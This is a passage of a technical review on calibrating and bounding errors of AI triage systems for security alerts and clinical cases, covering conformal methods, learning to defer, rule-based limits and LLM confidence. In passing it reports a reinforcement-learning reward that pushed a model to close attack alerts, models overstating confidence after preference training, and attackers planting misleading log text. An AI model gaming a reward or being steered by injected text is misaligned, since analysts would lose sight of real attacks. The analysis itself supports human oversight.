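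2. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the allowed error rate.
3. For a new case, keep every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most *q*.

Suppose a SOC has nine labelled alerts with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.80. With α = 10%, *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so *q* is the largest score, 0.80, and the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 20%. It keeps only the label "benign" for a new alert that the model rates 97% benign, but keeps both labels for one rated 70% benign and 30% malicious.

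Li and colleagues turn these sets into triage actions. The system releases a case if only the harmless label remains, flags it if only the dangerous one does, and defers it to a person if both or neither remain. With α = 20%, *k* falls to 8 and *q* to 0.40, so a label needs a probability of at least 60% to remain. The system would then release the 70% benign alert. It would defer an alert split 55 to 45, because neither label would remain.

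The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new alert could just as well have been any of the labelled ones. Each of the ten alerts is then equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore has a 10% chance of scoring above the other nine, and the set omits its true label only when that happens. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of pure noise gives a valid guarantee, although the sets it produces are useless.

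The 10% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes for a more general version of the theorem. A SOC draws one sample and keeps using it. With nine alerts, there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the ninth power) that the resulting threshold leaves out the true label more than 20% of the time. Larger samples reduce this variation, and some methods add an explicit confidence level that limits the chance of drawing a sample with too high an error rate.

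### Choosing which error to bound

The basic method pools all cases, so the 10% it may get wrong could be mostly attacks. Class-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for keeping each label, using only confirmed attacks for "malicious" and only harmless alerts for "benign". On average, at most a share α of attacks then lose the label "malicious", and the system can release only those attacks.

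Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of loss. Their rule starts from a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss between 0 and *B* that never increases with caution. It picks the least cautious λ for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × (average loss on the labelled cases) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the loss is 1 for a released attack and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes (released attacks + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α. With 10,000 labelled alerts and a target of 0.1%, the SOC can choose a threshold that releases up to nine of the labelled attacks. If the sample contains only 100 attacks, nine is 9% of them. To limit the share of attacks released to 1%, the SOC would apply the rule to the 100 attacks alone, and the threshold could then release none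 of them.

The same releases can therefore look safe or dangerous depending on the denominator. In the earlier example, the 20 released attacks made up 0.2% of all alerts, 0.25% of the released alerts and 20% of the attacks.

The first and third figures can only fall as the system becomes more cautious, but the second can rise. If a stricter threshold cuts releases from 1,000 to 200 and released attacks from five to two, the danger rate among releases doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with caution, their rule can miss its target by almost any amount. One remedy is to replace each case's loss with the worst value it takes at any more cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting only the average loss curve so that it never rises with caution. The second method is less conservative,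 but it guarantees the target only as the sample becomes very large.

### Certificates that a system can meet by doing nothing

Another weakness of bounding the share of all cases that are "automated and wrong" is that a system that never acts meets any such bound. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, calls such a certificate degenerate. The paper, posted in August 2026, came out of a training run in which a conventional classifier met its error target by deferring every alert. The collapse did not recur in 20 retrainings, but the bound does not rule it out.

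If a system acts on a share *A* of cases and is wrong on a share *Q* of those, it makes automated errors on a share *A* × *Q* of all cases. Bounding this product at α = 5% still allows a system that acts on 10% of alerts to be wrong on half of those. Li therefore also requires a minimum action rate ρ. The error rate among automated cases is then at most α / ρ, and the system handles at least a share ρ − α of all cases correctly. With α = 5% and ρ = 80%, the error rate is at most 6.25% and the share handled correctly is at least 75%. The true action rate is unknown, so Li estimates it on a separate sample of *m* alerts and subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2*m*)) to get a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

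Li tested this on alerts mapped to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Six open LLMs, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, assigned each alert to one of two or three techniques, depending on the dataset. The conformal layer used 200 labelled alerts and accepted a verdict only if a single technique remained in the set. With three datasets and four error targets, there were 72 combinations of model, dataset and target, and 65 of them stayed within the target on all five random splits of the data. At the 5% target, the systems attributed an average of 83.4% of alerts correctly and 1.5% wrongly.

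The average error was 3.6% among the alerts that the systems attributed automatically. The worst case was Gemma-2 9B on a dataset of traffic from connected devices. It met the 5% bound, but it acted on only 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. It was one of two configurations out of 18 that failed Li's check with a minimum action rate of 50%. In both, no threshold could reach that rate within the error target, so the SOC would need a better model or a looser target.

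However, a looser target can make this method worse. On one dataset, Qwen-3 8B without abstention was right on 96.7% of alerts, which already met a 20% error target. With the conformal layer set to 20%, it deferred 22% of alerts and attributed only 78% correctly. As in the nine-alert example, a larger α lowers *q* until many alerts keep no label, and the method counts these alerts as errors even though a person will read them. Choosing the threshold to bound wrong automatic verdicts directly would avoid this.

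The study is also less relevant to closing alerts than its title suggests. Li removed all benign traffic, so the bound applies only to errors in identifying the technique used in a known attack. A system could identify every technique correctly and still be poor at telling attacks from harmless activity.

### Guarantees for LLM judges

Much of the recent work on such bounds concerns LLM judges, models that grade the output of other models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method in which a judge chooses the better of two answers only when it is confident and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed that level of agreement while deciding almost 80% of the pairs.

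*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests each threshold on labelled pairs. Each right verdict that the judge accepts adds α points, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the threshold qualifies if the total is at least 1. With α = 10%, ten right verdicts and no errors are enough, as are 19 right and one wrong. The resulting error rates on new pairs were 9.7% to 9.9%, just under the 10% limit.

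*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper on fact-checking, lets an uncertain judge search the web before it abstains. The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Given the number of errors among *m* accepted verdicts, the bound is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. With no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), so certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 accepted verdicts.

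At that target, none of the four small judges could accept more than 2% of its verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At a 20% target, they accepted between 14% and 86%. The main results come from a search over many pairs of thresholds. On another dataset, this search raised the share that one judge could decide from 7% to 82% at the 20% target. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, and correcting for the search makes the method more conservative.

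A judge's confidence can also become a less reliable guide as the number of options grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often agreement with people failed to rise with a judge's confidence, on a scale where 0 is perfect order and about 0.5 is random. For a 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. Their method restores the order by first building a conformal shortlist and then picking from it. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist contains the right answer at least as often when the judge is more confident. A triage system that chooses among twenty queues would face the same difficulty.

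Bounding the overall error rate makes sense when a judge compares two answers, because neither answer is a rare and dangerous class. In triage, errors on rare, dangerous cases matter most, and a low overall error rate can hide them.

### What a bound on all errors leaves open

Let π be the base rate and *C* the share of dangerous cases whose sets keep the dangerous label. If the pooled method covers the true label in at least 1 − α of all cases, then even perfect coverage of the harmless cases gives

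1 − α ≤ π*C* + (1 − π),

which rearranges to

*C* ≥ max(0, 1 − α / π).

With α = 10% and a base rate of 22.8%, the pooled guarantee ensures correct verdicts for only 56% of dangerous cases. At the SOC's base rate of 1%, it doesn't ensure correct verdicts for any of them. A system that marks every alert benign is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 90% guarantee while releasing every attack. To protect 90% of attacks through a pooled guarantee, the SOC would have to set α at 0.1%.

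Class-wise calibration avoids this weakness, but it needs enough confirmed attacks. With *n* of them, the method takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and that position exists only if

(*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, or *n* ≥ (1 − α) / α.

Bounding the error rate at 10% requires at least 9 labelled attacks, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, the only safe convention is to keep the label "malicious" on every alert, so the system cannot release any. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a random sample of about 9,900 alerts will contain 99 attacks on average, and a 95% chance of getting at least 99 requires about 11,600. Khanna and colleagues estimate that labelling takes an hour per alert, so 9,900 labels would take five analysts a year.

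This SOC needs a miss rate below 10%, so nine attacks would not be enough to set its threshold. Missing ten of the day's 100 attacks would cost 500,000, while reviewing all 8,000 released alerts would cost 400,000. At a 1% rate, the one expected miss would cost 50,000. That rate requires at least 99 attacks, and with exactly 99, the SOC could release only alerts with lower danger scores than all of them. A single attack with a very low score could then stop nearly all automatic closing.

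### The lung cancer audit

Li and colleagues showed in May 2026 how this scarcity affects a clinical system. They took models trained on 420 lung cancer patients, 59.8% of whom died within two years, and applied them to 123 patients from another cohort, of whom 28 (22.8%) died. They treated the patients who died as the "dangerous" cases and asked how many of them the system would release without review.

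They divided the 123 patients at random into three groups with no overlap. The first 31 patients supplied a correction for the lower death rate, which shifts every score until the average prediction matches the observed rate. Another 31 set the conformal thresholds, and the remaining 61 tested the decisions. If the same patients had served two of these purposes, the results could have looked better than they were. The researchers repeated the split 200 times. For the model based on clinical data, with α = 10%, the averages were:

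| Method | Patients reviewed | Share of those who died that the system released | Death rate among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | none released |
| Pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Class-wise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The correction cut review by more than half, but it did so by releasing 39% of the patients who died. In the worst 5% of splits, it released 77% or more of them. Someone who looked only at the usual measures would miss this, because they would see less review and little change in the share of all patients whose set contained the true outcome, which went from 91.7% to 91.0%.

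Most of the patients who set the pooled threshold had survived. Before the correction, the model overestimated risk so much that no patient's set contained only the low-risk label. The correction lowered every score, which left many patients with only that label, including some who had low scores to begin with and later died. The pooled guarantee permits this as long as the total error stays near 10%. Patients whom the system released and who died made up 8.9% of all patients (0.228 × 39.0%), so the mistake that triage is supposed to prevent accounted for almost all of the 9.0% total error.

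This failure can also occur without a prevalence correction. With a second model, based on measurements from scans, the pooled method released 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the correction.

Class-wise calibration released very few of these patients because it released hardly anyone. A calibration group of 31 patients contains about seven deaths on average, and in 77% of splits it had fewer than the nine that the method needs. Scarce labels seem to be only part of the explanation, although Li and colleagues conclude that they were the bottleneck. When they tested a larger calibration group of 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, yet the system still sent 85.1% of patients to review.

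With about 14 deaths, the method must still set its threshold at the lowest score among them, so it should release about 1 in 15 (6.7%) of the patients who die. The audit found 6.6%. Even with those misses, the system could release only 15% of all patients. The clinical model had an AUROC of just 0.689 for predicting death, and a few more labels would not have fixed that.

The audit covers one small group, assembled after the fact, and the 200 splits reuse the same 123 people. Its exact rates may not hold at other hospitals, but the arithmetic behind them will still apply.

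### Can the labels be found?

Defenders of error bounds are right that the pooled system failed because it bounded the wrong error, and the class-wise results support this. They can also argue that scarce data hurts every method. Platt scaling fitted on seven deaths would still return a probability for every patient, with no sign that it was unreliable. Class-wise calibration is safer because it sends patients to review when it has too little evidence.

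A SOC could also collect 99 attacks from past incidents or from break-ins staged by its own testers, instead of labelling 9,900 random alerts, because the threshold for "malicious" depends only on attacks. Those attacks would have to resemble future ones, but records of past incidents leave out any attack that looked harmless enough for everyone to miss. If such attacks are missing, the threshold will be too lenient for the cases that the SOC most needs to catch.

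Another option is to check the released alerts directly. If a SOC randomly samples 2,995 of the alerts the system would release and finds no attacks, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives 95% confidence that the danger rate among such alerts is below 0.1%. If the sample contains one attack, the SOC needs about 4,700 alerts to reach the same conclusion. This is practical for an organisation that handles 10,000 alerts a day. However, if the system releases 8,000 of them, a 0.1% danger rate still allows eight missed attacks a day, or 8% of all attacks. To show that the system misses no more than one a day, the SOC would need about 24,000 alerts with no attacks among them. An average of 0.1% can also include some alerts that are much more dangerous, which the cost rule would send to an analyst.

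### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that past and future cases are exchangeable. A SOC breaks this assumption when it adds a detection rule, installs new software or attracts a new kind of attacker.

Class-wise calibration has an advantage if only the base rate changes. Suppose attacks rise from 1% to 5% of alerts but look the same as before. The system will still release at most 1% of attacks on average, although it will release five times as many. The danger rate among released alerts will also rise, so a bound on that rate would no longer hold. Li and colleagues also show that shifting or stretching all the scores leaves class-wise decisions unchanged, because it preserves the order within each class. A class-wise system therefore needs no prevalence correction.

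In practice, the cases themselves often change too. The lung cancer audit included a conformal method that adjusts for a new base rate by assuming that patients with the same outcome look alike in both cohorts. With the scan-based model, this method released 84.5% of the patients who died.

Results from other tests of drift depend on what changed. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got largely different pages, but the error rates stayed below their targets. This was a mild test because the questions and answers stayed the same. Li applied thresholds set on one security dataset to another, and wrong attributions stayed below 5% in all eight trials. In one trial, though, the system correctly attributed only 4.3% of alerts because it deferred nearly all the others.

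Kotte's transfers were harder. Thresholds set on one dataset exceeded their 10% error target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result also failed on 14, although under gradual change it had cut violations from 15 of 25 configurations to one. A stricter monitor, which abstains whenever it cannot certify the current error rate, met the target on all 16. On data where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of cases.

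That monitor needs the correct verdict for every case, including those it hands over. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the cases it automates. A SOC usually has the opposite problem, because its analysts determine the correct verdict for the alerts they read but seldom look at the ones the system closed. If attackers learn to produce alerts that the system closes, the records from reviewed alerts may show no change. The SOC can therefore keep the bound valid only by having people check a random sample of closed alerts.

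## The case for dividing work by rules or by who is likelier to be right

Corrections and error bounds both start from the model's own score, but some people think this score should not decide who handles a case. Some would compare the model with the person who would take over, because handing a hard case to someone who will do no better wastes a review. Others would set rules beforehand about which cases a model may close, so that it could not close an alert on a critical server however high its score.

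### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Researchers call the comparison learning to defer. If all errors are equally bad and reviews cost nothing, the best rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is to hand over a case *x* when

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(model's most likely label is right | *x*).

This can be the opposite of handing over whatever the model is unsure about. Here are two alerts with made-up figures:

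| Alert | Model right | Analyst right | Review if model is below 90% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled script | 70% | 65% | Analyst | Model |
| Login from abroad | 94% | 99% | Model | Analyst |

A confidence threshold sends the analyst the wrong alert, the one about the script. The analyst has no special insight into the script, but can phone the employee and ask about the login.

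When reviews cost something, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee to each expert's expected loss. For the SOC, this leads back to the cost rule for analysts who miss some attacks, except that the share they recognise, *s*, now depends on the kind of alert. A review is worthwhile only if

*p* × *s* × *M* > *R*.

Suppose a review costs 50 and a missed attack costs 50,000. A script has a 0.3% chance of being an attack, but analysts would recognise only 20% of such attacks, so reading it saves 30 on average, less than the review costs. A login has a 0.15% chance of being an attack, and analysts would recognise 90% of those, so reading it saves 67.5. The SOC should therefore read the login and close the script, although the script is twice as likely to be an attack. Even a perfectly accurate danger score would rank the script first.

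### Training a system to defer

The idea goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), in which Madras and colleagues found that a system could be more accurate and fairer if it considered the expert's strengths and biases when deciding whether to pass them a case.

Such a system should minimise the errors made by whoever handles each case. But an error count changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions for any number of labels. The model has one output for each label and another for "defer", and the outputs sum to 1. The loss on a training case is

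−log(output for the true label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer").

If the expert is right on such cases with probability *q*, the average loss is lowest when the output for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the output for "defer" is *q* / (1 + *q*). For an alert that is 70% likely to be benign, with an analyst who is right 80% of the time, the outputs would be 0.39 for benign, 0.17 for malicious and 0.44 for "defer". The system picks the highest output, so it hands the alert to the analyst. This version treats all errors alike, but Mozannar and Sontag also give one that weights errors differently.

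Every training case needs both the true label and the expert's answer. A SOC that rents its LLM usually can't retrain it this way, but it can train a separate component to decide when to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both approaches and allows for several experts.

The model's uncertainty is still useful as an input. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added it to a system that diagnoses fluid around the lungs. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, at the same F1 score of 0.96.

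### When the reviewers are busy

If the SOC can review only 2,000 alerts a day, it should still start with those that offer the largest expected savings, which now means those with the highest *p* × *s* × *M*. This is the same as raising the review cost *R* until only 2,000 alerts qualify. But alerts arrive one at a time, and each one sent to review delays the ones behind it.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the rule. Their system sends an LLM's answer for review when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it will cause. In a simplified example, an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and each hour of waiting costs 1. One analyst takes two hours per case, and no new cases arrive. If no cases are waiting, deferring a case costs 7, so the system should defer any answer less than 93% likely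 to be right. If nine cases are ahead of it, the case takes 20 hours and deferring it costs 25, so the threshold drops to 75%.

The system also has to estimate how accurate the LLM is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the answers it defers. If a few lucky early results made one level look safe, the system might accept every later answer at that level and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In tests on maths and medical questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when experts fell behind and none when they kept up.

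Their model assumes that experts are always right, so it can't weigh the LLM's chance of error against the expert's. It also accepts every LLM answer once the queue is full, which in a SOC would mean closing alerts because the analysts were busy. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead describes a method that learns what each agent is good at as the work goes on and limits each agent's long-run workload.

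### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) applies deferral to medical images with a system called CoDoC. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, which helps because hospitals are often not allowed to alter the products they buy. It learns from past cases for which the hospital has the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians do better, given a chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because confirmed cancers are scarce. CoDoC then sends a new image to clinicians if its score falls in a range where it estimates that they do better.

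The table gives sensitivity (the share of disease found) and then specificity (the share of healthy people cleared), in percent:

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast screening, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US breast screening, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, third AI product | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
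| Tuberculosis, fifth AI product | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC reduced readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The American result is less certain because its test set had only about 30 cancers.

For two of the five tuberculosis products, including the fifth, CoDoC was not significantly better than the AI alone. To see whether any rule based on the score could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test answers, but it still gained almost nothing. Both products were much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not pick out the cases where a radiologist would have done better.

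A simple search for the best cut-offs on the AI's score did almost as well as CoDoC when past cases were plentiful. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recording what the clinicians decided, which a simple method can use. Both methods treat images with the same score alike, even if some are much easier for a person to read.

These were simulations that reused readings from when clinicians read every case. Clinicians might read differently if they saw only the cases an AI passed to them.

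*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver scarring that follows the same approach and cut radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Deferral depends on differences like the one in this study, where the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring.

### How well anyone knows the reviewers' accuracy

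CoDoC measures clinicians' accuracy once and then treats it as fixed. This worked reasonably well across people in the British data, where the system improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose decisions it had not seen in training. But the same person's accuracy can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

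Their own system makes deferral depend on the time and on the person's recent record. They tested it on recorded answers from three people whose accuracy had changed during an image-labelling session. It raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a deferral system that ignored time, although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern. In simulations, hiding the person's recent results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Those results mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

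Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, link an expert's accuracy to workload instead. One of their simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% after a short warm-up and then declines towards 50%. Each deferred case tires the expert, so the system has to save some deferrals for later. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also allows for experts whose availability changes over time.

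In the experiments by Mou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated experts are equally accurate on easy and hard cases. These simulations therefore can't show whether the systems learn which kinds of case a person is good at. The SOC would need to know this for scripts and logins.

Even if analysts' accuracy were stable, it would be hard to measure in a SOC. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but the only record of whether an alert was an attack is often the analyst's verdict. Analysts scored against their own verdicts would always be right, so the rule would send them every case it could. The SOC could plant known attacks instead. If analysts caught 80 of 100 planted attacks of one kind, the true catch rate would lie roughly between 72% and 88%, and the SOC would need another hundred for each other kind. The catch rate matters because reading the login alert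 in the earlier example stops being worthwhile if analysts catch fewer than two thirds of such attacks. Mou and colleagues point out that the system would also have to keep sending some cases to people it has rated unreliable, or it could not detect that they had recovered.

### Fixed limits on what a model may close

Rules make most of these measurements unnecessary. A SOC can decide that no model may close an alert that involves a server with customer records or that several detectors rate as serious. The model's confidence then matters only for the alerts that the rules allow it to close.

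Canale tested this approach in November 2026 on a simulated company with 200 employees and 26 kinds of attack, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Detection software gives each suspicious signal a weight *w* and raises the risk score *r* of the user or machine involved to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

For example, two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 produce a risk score of 0.7. The score fades over a few hours, and a high enough score raises an alert.

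When an LLM judged all of these alerts, it cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But the detectors had found 39 attacks, and the LLM closed every alert for 12 to 17 of them (31% to 44%), depending on the model, so analysts would never have seen those attacks. Canale then let the weaker of the two LLMs close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that model had lost, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

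The confidence condition had no effect on a small open model that Canale fine-tuned for the task, because the model gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, the same number as in all of its training examples. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to close alerts. The reward for the verdict was 1 for closing a harmless alert and −1 for closing an attack. Sending a harmless alert to review earned 0, and sending an attack to review earned 0.5. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing and 0.5*p* for reviewing, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. On kinds of attack not seen in training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

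In the complete pipeline, rare and severe signals and all alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model judges the rest and needs a confidence of 0.9 to close one. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, which left 25 that depended on it:

| Model at the end of the pipeline | False positives a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
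|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one round of fine-tuning | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two rounds of fine-tuning | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. Losing none of 25 attacks is weak evidence of safety, because the true loss rate could still be as high as 11% by the Clopper–Pearson formula. Gemini 4 lost four attacks in three more simulated periods, which were created after Canale had finalized the design.

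### What the limits contributed

Much of the improvement came from better detection. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it judged alerts from a simple detector and 67% with a detector that combined evidence across linked users and machines. Both setups produced 3.3 false positives a day. With the better detector, removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost only four more attacks over the three periods and produced 2.5 fewer false positives a day.

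The limits do cap the damage. Even if the model had closed everything it was allowed to, it would have hidden at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks, or 20%. The small model with one round of fine-tuning hid 15, so the choice of model still matters a great deal within those limits.

The ceiling applies only to attacks the detectors have found. The detectors caught 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used to tune the rules but only 17% of the others. Rules written with known attacks in mind are likely to have the same weakness.

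Canale built the simulated company, the attacks, the detection rules and the pipeline, so another team's attacks might expose weaknesses that Canale's did not. The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines detected a team of test attackers only once at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

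Another advantage of fixed limits is that they still hold when an attacker has written misleading text into the logs the model reads.

### Legal duties of human oversight

European Union law also limits how much a triage system may do without people. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make sure people can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, but it does not require a person to check every verdict. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. The list does not name the sorting of security alerts.

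These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the oversight requirements unchanged.

### The reply from those who trust corrected scores

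Supporters of correction can point out that both alternatives still rely on scores. Learning to defer compares two probabilities, so an overconfident model will keep cases it should hand over. Canale's policy replaces the model's confidence with a threshold on the risk score, which is not a calibrated probability either. A SOC could instead fit a single correction that takes the risk score, the kind of machine and the model's confidence as inputs, and then apply the cost rule. Analysts would no longer have to read an alert just because a rule reserved it for them. Canale recommends calibrating the probability of the model's verdict on separate alerts, which would be a step in this direction, but did not test it.

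The case for rules is strongest when something goes wrong with the model. If an update makes the model close alerts far too readily, a correction fitted to last month's version gives no protection, but the rules would still have sent 102 of Canale's 127 attacks to analysts. That protection depends on analysts having time to read the alerts that the rules reserve for them. If the rules set aside 3,000 alerts a day and the analysts can read 2,000, the SOC still needs a score to decide which 1,000 to leave unread.

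## Whether language models' confidence tells right verdicts from wrong ones

A score can help a SOC choose which alerts to leave unread only if it is usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Early research on LLMs was encouraging. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2022 in which models gave calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. Pretraining may help explain this. It teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, usually with the log loss as the penalty. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the model does best by giving each possible next word its true probability.

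Developers then trained chat models on human preferences, which rewards the answers people like. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may teach models to overstate their confidence if people like a confident tone. By 2024, researchers had found that preference training distorted models' probabilities, and that models' stated confidence was usually too high and clustered on a few round values.

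Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better. On questions about life expectancy, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

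### Wrong level and wrong order

A model that is 9 points too confident has scores at the wrong level, and recalibration can repair that. If its wrong verdicts get scores as high as its right ones, the scores are in the wrong order, and recalibration cannot help. The Brier score reflects both problems. For a model with overall accuracy *a*,

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + miscalibration − resolution.

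Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and *a*, so it is zero if the model is right equally often at every level. For the SOC's day of 10,000 verdicts, the sum is 0.088 + 0.002 − 0.014 = 0.076.

Two scores can have the same calibration error and very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and a signal from inside the model. Their expected calibration errors were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Some of that difference may be because each signal covered a different set of questions.

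Calibration can also improve without any improvement in ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reduced this to 0.044, but the two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The classifier improved only the level of confidence, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much the same without access to the model's internals.

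A model's confidence may help tell right answers from wrong ones even when it is far too high on average. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 choices in a collaborative task and got 53% of them right, with an average confidence of 97.3%. Temperature scaling lowered the average confidence to 53.1%, close to its accuracy, but required a temperature of 16.5. Confidence ranked right choices above wrong ones poorly both before scaling (AUROC 0.644) and after it (0.623), and the difference could be due to chance.

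### Recent models on question answering

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model picked one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%.

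Accuracy affects the Brier score too, so the last column below shows what each model would have scored by stating its own overall accuracy every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | With constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
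| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
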